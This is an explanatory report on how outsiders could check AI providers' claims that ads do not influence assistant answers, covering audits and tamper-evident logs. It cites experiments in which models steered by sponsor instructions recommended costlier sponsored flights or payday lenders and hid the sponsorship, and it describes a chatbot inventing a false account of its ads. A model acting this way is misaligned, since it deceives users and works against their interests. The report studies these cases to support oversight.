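# Tamper-evident logs of model versions, system prompts and ad decisions in AI assistants

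## The claim that ads do not influence answers, and what outsiders can check

Several widely used AI assistants now earn money from advertising, including OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and promised from the start that they would not affect its answers. Such a promise is hard to check after the fact. An auditor who wants to know whether an advertiser influenced an answer given months ago needs a record of how that answer was produced, and a reason to believe that nobody has edited the record since. Computer scientists have tools that could help with both: logs that expose tampering, short fingerprints of the model and its instructions, and entries documenting how a company picked each ad.

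OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026) reports annualised ad revenue of $1 billion, from tens of thousands of advertisers in over 40 countries. Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026) describes that figure as one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and estimates that OpenAI had actually booked around $330 million by then.

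### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI calls its commitment *answer independence*. Its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says, "Ads do not influence answers. Ads are separate and clearly labeled." OpenAI also claims on the page that ads "run on separate systems from our chat model" and that advertisers have "no ability to shape, rank, or alter ChatGPT's responses".

An auditor would have to test the claims of separation and answer independence in different ways. Separation is a fact about how the software is built, and it doesn't rule out influence by itself because separate systems can still exchange data. ChatGPT passes data to the ads system in at least one direction. The ads system uses the current conversation to pick a relevant ad and, for people who have ad personalization switched on, can also use ChatGPT's replies. Answer independence requires that nothing pass from the ads system back to ChatGPT.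 OpenAI documents one exception. ChatGPT has no access to the ads on the screen by default, but a user can select "Ask ChatGPT" from a menu to add an ad to the conversation and ask about it.

The launch post, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), goes a little further and states that answers "are optimized based on what's most helpful to you". This matters because answer independence, read literally, covers only ads. A company could keep every ad away from its model and still train the model to favor advertisers or the company's own shop. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users cannot check for such a tilt without access to the training data or to fine-tuning, the later rounds of training that adjust a finished model. The wider term *commercial input* covers these cases too. It means anything that serves the commercial interest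 of a paying party or the provider and reaches the process producing an answer, whether ad text, a sponsor's instruction or training toward advertisers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has ruled out some of these inputs. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI to Show Ads in ChatGPT for Logged-In U.S. Adults* (2026), he wrote that the company will not "accept money" to influence responses.

Other providers set different limits on ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) collected their official statements as of May 2026. Microsoft places ads below the answers of its assistant Copilot and introduces them with an "ad voice" that explains their connection to the conversation. Google shows ads above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews, the generated summaries on its search page. Google had no plans for ads in its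 separate Gemini app in January 2026, as Goldman reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). Anthropic promises that its assistant Claude will carry no ads, that advertisers will not influence its responses, and that it will not include product placements nobody asked for. Anthropic's promise is the simplest to state, but it is no easier to check from outside, because it also concerns what did not go into an answer.

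Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented commercial system that auctions space inside the generated text. This somewhat supports the companies' claim that ads do not influence answers, though the finding covers only what companies publish.

### How an answer comes about

A language model consists mainly of *weights*, billions of numbers set during training that stay the same until the provider installs a new version. The model produces output only when software gives it text to continue. The *context* is all the text and other data the model receives for one answer. It usually opens with the *system prompt*, instructions, mostly hidden from the user, that the provider or an app's operator places before the user's message. The conversation so far comes next. Some products also add memories from earlier chats, retrieved documents and the results of tools such as web search.

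The software then runs the context through the weights to get a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. In an invented example, a user asks for a good salsa, and the model has a 12 per cent chance of naming brand A first and a 9 per cent chance of naming brand B first. One sentence in the system prompt praising brand B might raise its chance to 30 per cent. The answer would read just as naturally, and a user who received brand B could not tell whether the prompt had changed the odds.

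The same question can also produce different answers from identical inputs because of the random draw, so one odd recommendation is poor evidence that ads influenced the answer.

### What a test from outside observes

Asking the assistant is the simplest check, but it does not work. In AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, a reporter who saw no ads asked ChatGPT why. ChatGPT produced an explanation, complete with a chart, that ads appeared only on mobile devices, which an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed was untrue. A model generates text about its own circumstances the same way it generates any other text, and it has little information to base an answer on unless its context contains the facts about the ads system.

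In March 2026 OpenAI offered its own evidence, reporting that the ads pilot had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust. But these measures track how users react, and in the experiments that Qiu and Mei review, users often failed to notice ads woven into a chatbot's replies. Trust could therefore hold steady even if ads were influencing the answers, as long as users didn't notice.

Independent researchers have done better with an *algorithm audit*, which means querying a system repeatedly and drawing inferences from its outputs. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) gives this definition, following earlier work by Metaxa and colleagues. In a *sock-puppet audit*, researchers send the queries through simulated users they control. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa ran a sock-puppet audit on ChatGPT and published it in August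 2026 as *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*. The fullest press account is Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

The researchers built 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. They used 335 prompts to generate more than 127,000 conversations, an average of about four for each combination of account and prompt. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, about one ad for every 35 conversations. Retail and information-sector companies accounted for about 57 per cent of the ads.

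Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98. If that odds ratio holds across the whole range, an income $50,000 higher corresponds to odds about 0.36 times as high. The researchers could not say why income mattered. They found no statistically significant relationship with race, but warned that their sample was too small to settle that point. They also reported that the ads were clearly separated from the text of the response.

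That last finding supports the part of answer independence that concerns labels and layout, but leaves open whether ads influence the answers themselves. The researchers could record which ads appeared, to which accounts and where on the screen, but they could not see the system prompt, the rest of the context that OpenAI's servers assembled, or the weights. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) lists limited observability, unrepresentative samples and biased inference among the standing problems of audits without inside access.

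Comparing an ad with the answer above it does not show whether the ad influenced the answer. The ads system picks ads to fit the conversation, so if ChatGPT recommends a brand of enchilada kit, an ad for the same brand is likely to appear underneath even if the model received nothing from the advertiser.

A better outside test would compare answers given with and without ads. This is possible because people on OpenAI's Free plan can choose an ad-free version in return for lower usage limits and fewer tools. Researchers could put the same shopping questions to both versions and count how often each brand appears. If a brand appeared in 20 per cent of answers without ads and 30 per cent with them, about 290 answers from each version would usually be enough to detect the difference (at the conventional 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power). Researchers would need about 6,500 answers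 from each version to detect a rise from 20 to 22 per cent, which is well within the scale of the August audit.

The comparison would still miss a preference for advertisers that OpenAI had trained into the weights if both versions ran on the same weights, because the two sets of answers would match. A positive result would also be an average over newly generated answers, so an auditor could not use it to determine whether a commercial input was present in a particular past conversation with ChatGPT.

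### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Any evidence about that single answer is on the provider's computers. The provider has an interest in what the evidence shows, so a printout from its database is no more trustworthy than its word. Three cryptographic building blocks can make such records harder to alter undetected.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data. It changes if the data change, and nobody can compute the data back from it. The common hash function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. For "Hello", the string begins 185f8db3. A system prompt of several thousand words, or a file of weights filling many disks, also yields 64 characters, and an auditor who holds the old hash can check whether a file produced later is the same one. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a study measuring advertising in the tools that AI agents call, fixed its list of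 test queries before the first call and printed the first eight characters of the list's SHA-256 hash, e61aaa21. Eight characters allow only about 4.3 billion combinations, few enough for a computer to search for a second list that matches, so a serious record needs the full string. It also needs a date that others can confirm, because a hash shows that data have not changed since somebody wrote the hash down, but not when they wrote it down.

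A *digital signature* ties a statement to whoever signed it. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A provider might sign the line "answer 5120, 3 March, no ad text in context". If somebody later changes the date or deletes the word "no", the check fails. The provider also cannot plausibly deny signing the original unless it can show that someone stole its key. The signed line may still be false, but the provider is answerable for it if an auditor later shows that it is.

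A *commitment* publicly fixes data without revealing them, which is important for conversations with an assistant because they are often private. A plain hash is often not enough for this. If a record holds only "sponsor instruction: yes" or "sponsor instruction: no", an outsider can hash both phrases and see which one matches. To prevent such guessing, the provider adds a long secret random number to the phrase before hashing and publishes only the hash. The provider later gives an auditor the phrase and the random number, and the auditor recomputes the hash. The provider cannot switch from "yes" to "no" before the audit, because no known method can find another random number that gives the same hash.

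### Presence, effect and disclosure

The claim that "ads do not influence answers" combines three questions that need different evidence: whether a commercial input was present when the model produced the answer, whether it changed the answer, and whether the provider disclosed it to the user.

These can vary independently. When a user presses "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, a commercial input is present and the user knows it. A hotel chain's slogan in a system prompt would be present during a conversation about long division but would probably not change the answers. Training a model to favor advertisers could change many answers even if no ad text appeared in its context and users saw no label.

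Qiu and Mei define the effect precisely. Let *x* be a product, *u* the user's preferences, *c* the situation and π a commercial intervention. The influence of π is then

P(*x* | do(π), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*),

the probability that the model recommends *x*, or that the user ends up with it, when somebody makes the intervention, minus the same probability when nobody does. If the salsa from brand B comes up first in 30 runs out of 100 with the sponsor's sentence and in 9 without it, the influence is about 21 percentage points. The quantity belongs to a set of runs. For a single past answer the second term describes something that never happened, and an auditor can only estimate it by running the same model on the same context with the commercial input removed.

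A complete record of the inputs could establish whether ad content reached the model through the context, and a record of what appeared on the user's screen could establish whether it was disclosed. Testing whether the ad content affected the answer means rerunning the model, which requires both the input records and continued access to the weights.

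## The points at which commercial content can enter an answer

An auditor looking for a commercial input first has to know where it could have entered, because different steps leave traces in different records. ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer, but a sponsor could also change the answer itself, while the provider is training the model or later, when software arranges the finished text on the screen.

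### Paid placement, self-preferencing and outside manipulation

Qiu and Mei distinguish three origins of commercial influence. In paid advertising, a company pays the provider. In self-preferencing, the provider favors its own products without being paid. In third-party steering, an outsider plants or rewrites material that the model will read, such as a web page or a product description, without the provider's cooperation. Qiu and Mei match each origin with a different remedy: disclosure for paid advertising, antitrust enforcement for self-preferencing, and platform security for third-party steering.

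Different commercial influences can lead to the same sentence in an answer. Suppose an assistant recommends a particular note-taking app. The app's maker may have paid for the recommendation, the provider may own the app, or the maker may have filled the web with flattering comparison pages. An auditor could find the text that favored the app in a log of the inputs, but usually not who arranged for it to be there. To learn that, the auditor would also need contracts, payment records and a record of where each piece of text came from. A provider that truthfully denies taking any money may still have served an answer shaped by a company's marketing.

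### Training

Providers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it on example answers, and usually also with *reinforcement learning*, in which people or software score the model's answers and training uses these scores, the *reward signal*, to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A sponsor could influence training through example answers that praise its products, or through extra reward for naming them. The influence could also be less deliberate. If a provider rewarded answers that led to purchases through its own checkout, the model might come to favor products sold there, even if no one had specified a brand. Outsiders could also publish promotional pages in the hope that the provider would collect them as training data.

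A commercial preference learned in training would not appear in the context of a later answer. An auditor would need a record of the training data, reward rules and fine-tuning runs behind each model version, with hashes to prevent the provider from substituting a cleaner set afterwards. Even then, the source of the preference would be difficult to find, because it can come from thousands of examples that look harmless individually.

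### The system prompt

Steering a model through its system prompt costs far less than retraining it, and there is good evidence that it works. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from seven families. They told each model that it was an assistant on a flight-booking website and added a mild request, which in one version was to "prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai. The model could choose between two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $699. The paper describes the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, though the midpoints of the price ranges differ by a factor of about 2.25.

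The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so an airline's reputation could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting and customer type. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. Two rewordings of the request made no statistically significant difference.

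Qiu and Mei define influence as the rate with a sponsor's request minus the rate without one. These rates omit that subtraction because every trial included a request. The difference is probably small here, because a model would otherwise have little reason to pick the more expensive of two similar flights.

In a further experiment, the customer asked to book a specific airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative anyway in 88 per cent of trials, and in 89 per cent of those cases it did not disclose the sponsorship. Across models, the average concealment rate was 65 per cent. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so a customer who checked those details would have found nothing wrong. Routine quality tests may not reveal a sponsor's instruction either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports a performance loss of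 only about 2 per cent on certain benchmarks when chatbots were prompted to serve ads while answering.

An auditor who has the prompt still cannot tell from its wording how it will affect a model's answers. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interest, many models recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended more, often at rates above 90 per cent.

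The log needs to contain the exact system prompt used for the answer, including anything the app's operator added, because operators can give a model goals that users never see.

### What a replication found

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these experiments on twelve models. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download. The other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were also in the original study. They ran 100 trials of each experiment on each model, whereas Wu and colleagues typically ran 400.

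The main result replicated. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of trials on average (range 17 to 81 per cent), and the two OpenAI models did so in 53 per cent. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to customers whose description suggested wealth, as most models had in the original study. A harsher experiment also replicated, in which a user in financial trouble asked for advice while the system prompt named payday lenders as sponsors. Wu and colleagues had found that every model they tested this way except Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders at least 60 per cent of the time. In the replication, the models mentioned such loans in 1,158 of 1,200 trials, though that count may include a few warnings against them.

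Other results did not match the original paper's. GPT-3.5 Turbo brought up the sponsored alternative to a requested flight in 11 per cent of trials, compared with 73 to 86 per cent in the original. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45 per cent, compared with the 71 per cent that Maier and colleagues inferred from the original paper. They suspect that OpenAI changed the model behind the name "GPT-4o" between the two studies. If so, an auditor with a record that gives only a product name could not tell which model produced an answer.

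The replication's main numerical agreement with the original is also weaker than it looks. Maier and colleagues obtained a regression intercept of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with the original's 0.86 as if both were on the same scale. Their figure is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69 per cent, whereas the original's figures appear to be probabilities. Wu and colleagues report an intercept of 0.00 and a perfect fit for Claude 4.5 Opus, which makes sense if the model never chose the sponsored flight but not if zero means even odds. If so, the fair comparison is roughly 69 against 86 per cent. Maier and colleagues' inference of 71 per cent for GPT-4o rests on the same assumption about scale, and correcting it would widen that gap too.

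Both teams used a language model to classify the answers. On the same 1,000 replies, Maier and colleagues measured a sponsored rate of 47 per cent with GPT-4o as the judge, 65 per cent with gpt-oss-120b and 71 per cent with GPT-4o mini. A provider's log should hold the answer itself, not just a label such as "no sponsored content", because another classifier might label the same text differently.

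The replication's title refers to a user's defense, which is a short request for a neutral comparison table. Adding this request cut the sponsored rate from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent on the open-weight models and to zero on the two from OpenAI. But the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table cut the rate to 2.4 per cent, so the table probably contributed little.

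### Conversation and memory

Personalization can bring commercial content into an answer long after that content reached the system. An assistant might store a note that a user "prefers" a certain brand and load it into the context of every later shopping question. Qiu and Mei point out that such an entry affects future answers at no further cost and does not expire on its own. The note might come from a real preference, a sponsor or a promotional page that the assistant summarized.

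The "Ask ChatGPT" option, the exception that lets a user show ChatGPT an ad, is a documented way for ad content to reach later answers. OpenAI states that advertisers do not influence what ChatGPT writes about the ad, and that viewing, hiding or clicking an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. But ChatGPT can refer to a conversation about a shared ad in future chats if the user has switched on the setting for referencing chat history. For example, a user might ask about an ad for running shoes in March and about marathon training in June. If ChatGPT draws on the March conversation, the ad could affect the June answer without being mentioned in June.

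This is a mild case, since the user chose to share the ad. Still, an auditor who examined only the June conversation could wrongly conclude that the answer had no commercial input. The record would have to list every memory and earlier chat that the software loaded for the answer, with its date and origin.

### Retrieved documents

Many assistants search the web or a private collection before answering, an approach called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software scores documents for relevance and puts the best ones into the context. Qiu and Mei describe how advertising could work here. The provider adds a bonus to the score of documents whose owners have paid. If *D* is the set of retrieved documents, *q* the question, *u* the user's preferences and *s* the scoring rule with its bonus, the probability of recommending product *x* is

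P(*x* | *u*, *q*, *s*) = Σ P(*x* | *u*, *D*, *q*) · P(*D* | *q*, *s*),

summed over all possible sets of documents. The payment changes only the last factor, which is the chance of retrieving each set.

In a hypothetical example, a model recommends brand B 50 per cent of the time when it has read a certain favorable review and 10 per cent of the time when it has not. If the software retrieves the review for 20 per cent of questions, the overall rate is 18 per cent. If a paid bonus to the review's retrieval score raises retrieval to 60 per cent, the overall rate rises to 34 per cent with the same model and system prompt. The documents in the context may all be honest, but their selection is biased. An auditor therefore needs the candidates the software passed over, and their scores, as well as the documents it used.

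Outside manipulation is especially easy at this point because anyone can publish a web page. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues in which manipulated web content made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a target camera. They also cite work by Aggarwal and colleagues, who raised a source's visibility in generated answers by up to about 40 per cent with changes such as adding quotations and statistics. The provider may not know about such manipulation, but a saved copy of each page as the model received it would preserve the evidence even if the publisher later edited or deleted the original.

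### Tool results

An assistant that acts as an agent can call outside services to search for flights, compare prices or place an order. If it calls Expedia and not Booking.com, as in Qiu and Mei's example, offers found only on Booking.com cannot appear in the answer. A provider with a commission agreement could influence which service the assistant calls without changing the results.

Tool results can also carry ads. *Ads for Agents* is a census of servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools. When an agent calls a tool on one of these servers, it adds the response, including any ads, to the model's context. In November 2026 the researchers contacted 332,130 server addresses, of which 101,363 responded without a login and listed their tools. They then sent harmless read-only queries to the tools and had language models classify the responses.

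The researchers found evidence of ads on 579 servers, or 0.57 per cent, and 226 of these returned ads in their results. Server operators had inserted at least 54 per cent of the ads themselves, and the researchers could not identify who placed another 42 per cent. Only 9.3 per cent of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label. About 65 per cent of the ad links hid their destination, often behind a redirect on the operator's own website. Qiu and Mei cite evidence that AI shopping agents penalize items labeled "Sponsored", which gives operators a commercial reason to omit the label.

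The census counts servers, not how much they are used, so one popular server with ads could matter more than hundreds of idle ones. Its count is also a lower bound, because the researchers could not query servers that require a login. Many of the ads were affiliate links, which earn the server's operator a commission on a sale, and such a link may be attached to a search result that would have appeared anyway. The company running the assistant may receive no money and may not know about the arrangement.

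The ads changed with the topic of a query and with whether the user wanted to buy something, so repeating a roughly similar query months later would not recover them. An auditor would need the list of available tools, the exact tool call and the server's complete response before any cleaning or summarizing.

### Generation

A provider could also alter the output as the model generates it, with no advertising in the weights or the context. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a proposal by Dütting and colleagues for a *token auction*. Each advertiser has a language model that produces probabilities for the next token, and the system combines these probabilities, giving more influence to higher bidders.

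In a simplified example, an ordinary model gives brand B a 9 per cent chance of coming next and the sponsor's model gives it 80 per cent. If the sponsor's bid buys 30 per cent of the weight, the combined chance is about 30 per cent. Wu and colleagues also mention, but did not test, *activation steering*, in which the provider would make a brand or theme more prominent by adjusting the numbers inside the model as it runs.

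An auditor reading the context could not detect an adjustment to the model's internal numbers or token probabilities. The provider would have to record any such adjustment and the bids behind it, along with the software and settings that ran the model.

### Editing and product cards

After the model has finished its answer, other software can still change what the user sees. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to place ads inside an answer at this stage. The model writes an ad-free answer, and the system divides it into segments with a possible ad slot between each adjacent pair. Advertisers, who never see the user's question, have already submitted finished ads and bid on broad subjects, or *genres*, such as hotels or airlines.

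For each slot, the system estimates how well every genre fits the surrounding text. It then approximates the value of slot *j* to advertiser *i* as

*w*(*i*, *j*) ≈ Σ *v*(*i*, *g*) · *c*(*g*, *j*),

where *v* is the advertiser's bid on genre *g*, *c* is the estimated probability that the genre fits the slot, and the sum runs over all genres. Suppose a hotel chain bids 50 cents on hotels and 10 cents on airlines. After a paragraph about places to stay, the fit might be 0.8 for hotels and 0.1 for airlines, which makes the slot worth 41 cents. After a paragraph about museums, with fits of 0.1 and 0.05, a slot would be worth 5.5 cents. An auction then assigns the slots and charges each winner for the value that the other bidders lose because of its win. The published version keeps every sentence of the original answer in its original order, and the provider can label each inserted ad.

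This design is relatively easy to audit because an auditor could compare the model's ad-free output with the displayed answer, and any difference should be a labeled ad. The ad-free output must be saved with a reliable timestamp, or a provider could make up a convenient original later. If the provider instead asked a model to blend the ads into the text, the auditor would have to separate them from the rest of the answer. Heineking and colleagues trained detectors on a dataset with 13,996 answers into which language models had inserted ads. Their larger detectors worked very well and mostly kept working when the advertising style changed, while lightweight ones often failed. But detectors rely on wording, and a paid mention can be worded exactly like an unpaid one.

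Product cards, the panels with a picture and price that some assistants show, can favor a sponsor even when the text does not. The software might move a paying shop's card to the top or leave out a product that competes with the provider's own. Qiu and Mei report that Perplexity ranks its product listings by algorithm and does not let advertisers pay to appear among related products. Checking this claim for a past answer would require the list of eligible products, their scores, the ranking rules in force and the order shown on screen.

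### Records needed at each entry point

| Entry point | Record needed | Possible without the provider's knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data used for each model version, with sources and hashes | Yes, through promotional pages that the provider collects |
| Reward signals | Scoring rules, raters' instructions and logs of training runs | Partly, if outsiders manipulate user ratings |
| System prompt | Exact text used for the answer, including an operator's additions | Yes, if an app's operator adds the content |
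| Conversation and memory | Messages, shared ads, and every memory or earlier chat loaded, with date and origin | Yes, if the assistant stores promotional text it has read |
| Retrieved documents | Saved copies of the documents used, plus the candidates, scores and any paid bonus | Yes, through manipulated web pages |
| Tool results | Tools on offer, tool chosen, exact call and full response | Yes, if the tool's operator inserts ads |
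| Generation | Software and settings, with any bids or adjustments applied while the model ran | Unlikely, since it requires control of the provider's software |
| Editing after generation | The model's original output and the displayed answer, both with times | Unlikely where the provider controls the display |
| Ranking of product cards | Eligible products, scores, ranking rules and the order shown | Yes, through misleading product data from sellers |

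## How append-only logs reveal later changes

A provider could keep every record in that table and still edit one before an audit. A record's hash would expose the edit only if someone outside the company already had the hash, and no auditor could collect a separate one for each of a billion answers. An *append-only log* allows new entries, but if the provider alters or removes an old one, an outsider who has saved a single short value can detect the change.

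The most important entries for this purpose are *answer records*. Each describes one answer and contains the time, the model version (the exact weights together with the settings and software that run them), the context and the output, each as a commitment.

### Linking each record to the previous one

The simplest append-only log is a *hash chain*. Each time the provider adds an entry, it hashes the entry together with the previous hash:

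*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || *entry*ᵢ)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean that the provider joins the two pieces of data end to end before hashing them. The first entry has no predecessor, so the provider uses a fixed starting value.

Suppose record 400 in a chain of answer records commits to a context that includes a sponsor's sentence. If the provider later replaces that record with one whose context omits the sentence, *h*₄₀₀ changes. The stored *h*₄₀₁ was computed from the old value, so an auditor who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch. Deleting record 400 or switching it with its neighbor also causes a mismatch.

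But this only catches a careless provider. The hash function is public and needs no secret key, so the provider can replace record 400, compute a new *h*₄₀₀, and recompute the 600 hashes after it. An auditor who sees only the rewritten chain will find nothing wrong. Removing the most recent records is even easier, because the first 990 entries of a valid chain are themselves a valid chain.

Rewriting an earlier record changes the last hash, *h*₁₀₀₀, because every earlier record feeds into it. An auditor who saved the original *h*₁₀₀₀ can detect a change anywhere in the history up to that point by comparing just 32 bytes. A hash chain can therefore expose tampering by its owner only if other people have copies of its past hashes.

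### Getting hashes out of the owner's hands

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) designed a scheme to let inventors prove when they had written something down without having to trust the company that issued the time stamps. A customer sends the company the hash of a document. The company returns a signed certificate containing the hash, the time, and data from the previous customer's certificate. It later tells the customer who the next customer was.

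Someone who doubts a time stamp can ask the next customer for their certificate, check that it contains the disputed hash, and continue along the chain for as long as they like. The company cannot insert a new document into last year's sequence, because last year's customers already have their certificates. Haber and Stornetta identified one remaining fraud, preparing a chain of fake certificates so long that even the most suspicious challenger gives up.

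The company Surety put the scheme into use in 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). Surety also prints a weekly summary hash in the New York Times, according to its *Our Technology*. To rewrite anything older than the last printed hash, it would have to replace newspapers all over the world. Entries from the current week have less protection. An AI provider would have a similar gap, since it could change a record until a hash covering it had left the company.

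*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) considers a different attacker, a hacker who takes over the computer that keeps the log. The computer starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. After each entry, it hashes the key to make a new one and erases the old one. A hacker who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501 and cannot recover the keys needed to forge earlier entries. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no method can protect entries written after the break-in, because the hacker then controls what the computer writes.

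Keys that change over time would help a provider defend its log against outsiders. They would do little to reassure an auditor who distrusts the provider, because the provider could keep a copy of the first key and derive all the others from it.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the log's owner may be dishonest from the beginning, which suits this auditor better. They require the owner to publish a signed value after each new entry and to show, whenever challenged, that a given entry is in the log or that the current log extends the one it published earlier. "Tamper-evidence requires auditing," they write, because a change goes undetected if nobody examines the log. Their method therefore relies on at least one honest auditor making these challenges.

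Crosby and Wallach also showed why a plain hash chain is impractical for a large log. The owner might have to send 800 megabytes of intermediate hashes to prove that a randomly chosen entry belongs to a chain of 80 million. Their prototype arranged the hashes as a tree, which reduced the proof to 3 kilobytes.

### A tree over eight answers

The tree is called a *Merkle tree* after Ralph Merkle, who introduced it in his 1979 doctoral thesis. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Russ Cox, 2019) explains in detail how to turn one into a log. A log of eight answer records is large enough to show how it works.

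The provider first hashes each record separately, which gives a1 for record 1, a2 for record 2, and so on up to a8. It then hashes these values in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains:

b1 = H(a1 || a2), b2 = H(a3 || a4), b3 = H(a5 || a6), b4 = H(a7 || a8)

c1 = H(b1 || b2), c2 = H(b3 || b4)

root = H(c1 || c2)

The final value is the *root*. Like the last hash of a chain, it depends on every record. If the provider changes one word in record 6, a6, b3, c2 and the root all change.

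An *inclusion proof* is a short proof that an entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the root and the provider produces record 6, claiming that it has been in the log all along. Along with the record, the provider sends three hashes: a5, b4 and c1. The auditor then does the following:

1. Hash record 6 to get a6.
2. Hash a5 and a6 together to get b3.
3. Hash b3 and b4 together to get c2.
4. Hash c1 and c2 together and compare the result with the root.

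If the values match, record 6 is the one the provider put in the tree. To pass off a different record, the provider would need other data that lead to the same root, and nobody knows how to find such data for SHA-256. The auditor needs no other records for this check.

The auditor receives a5, the hash of a record that is probably about a stranger's conversation. This is one reason the records should contain commitments, whose secret random numbers keep the auditor from guessing the contents of record 5.

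A *consistency proof* is a short proof that a later state of the log extends an earlier one. Suppose the auditor first visited when the log had six records. The provider computes the root of an incomplete tree by joining the largest complete parts, so the root at that time was H(c1 || b3). The log now has eight records and a new root. The provider sends c1, b3 and b4, and the auditor makes two calculations:

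H(c1 || b3) must equal the old root.

H(c1 || H(b3 || b4)) must equal the new root.

The same c1 and b3 appear in both calculations, and together they commit the provider to the contents of records 1 to 6. If the provider had altered record 2 between the two visits, c1 would be different. Sending the new c1 would make the first calculation fail, and sending the old one would make the second fail.

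Both proofs stay short because doubling the number of records adds only one level to the tree. An inclusion proof needs about one hash per level. Thirty levels are enough for 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, records, so an inclusion proof for one answer in a billion takes about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, roughly the size of a paragraph of text. Consistency proofs can be somewhat longer. In the storage layout that Cox recommends, they contain at most about three hashes per level, or just under 3 kilobytes for a billion records.

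The provider also needs little computation or storage to maintain the hashes. Cox calculates that adding a record requires slightly fewer than two new hashes on average. The hashes for a billion records would occupy about 64 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop, though the records themselves would take up far more space.

### Signed tree heads and split views

From time to time, the provider digitally signs and publishes a statement of the log's current size and root, called a *signed tree head* or, in some specifications, a checkpoint. The example checkpoint in one such specification, *tlog cosignature*, contains the log's name, its size (20,852,163 entries), its root, and two signatures.

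The signature prevents the provider from later denying that it issued a root. If an auditor has a signed tree head from March and the provider cannot supply a consistency proof between it and the current one, the auditor can show both tree heads to a regulator or a court.

How often the provider publishes a signed tree head also matters, because it can change a new record until the next one is published. Hourly publication gives it at most an hour to do so, while monthly publication might leave it time to receive a complaint about an answer and rewrite the record.

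Even with frequent tree heads, the provider can keep two logs and show them to different people, which is called a *split view*. For example, a user may hold a *receipt*, the provider's signed promise that the log contains a certain answer record, and that record may commit to a context containing ad text. The provider shows the user a log with that record, and shows the auditor another log with a record of an ad-free context in the same position. Both logs have correct hashes, valid signatures and valid proofs, so neither the user nor the auditor can find anything wrong unless they compare what they were shown.

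Cox explains that a split view, in which the provider shows a user and an auditor different logs, is hard to keep up. Both will check that every new tree head extends the last one they saw, so the provider can never merge the two logs and must always keep track of which version each person gets. If the user and the auditor ever compare tree heads, they will have two contradictory statements signed by the provider.

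Researchers have therefore proposed that users and auditors share tree heads with each other, a practice known as *gossip*. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2016) describes three ways of doing this for website certificates, one of which relies on an auditor the user already trusts. transparency.dev, a project that promotes such logs, argues in its slides that gossip doesn't protect against a compromised system. A user may have installed malicious software long before anyone compares tree heads. A delay would do less harm in an audit of old answers, but someone would still need to have saved the conflicting tree heads.

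### How witnesses expose a split view

A *witness* is an independent party that checks and countersigns the state of a log. The provider sends the witness each new tree head, with a consistency proof from the last one the witness signed. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new tree head and stores it. Otherwise, it refuses to sign. A witness sees only sizes and hashes, so a university or a consumer group could do the job without access to anyone's conversations.

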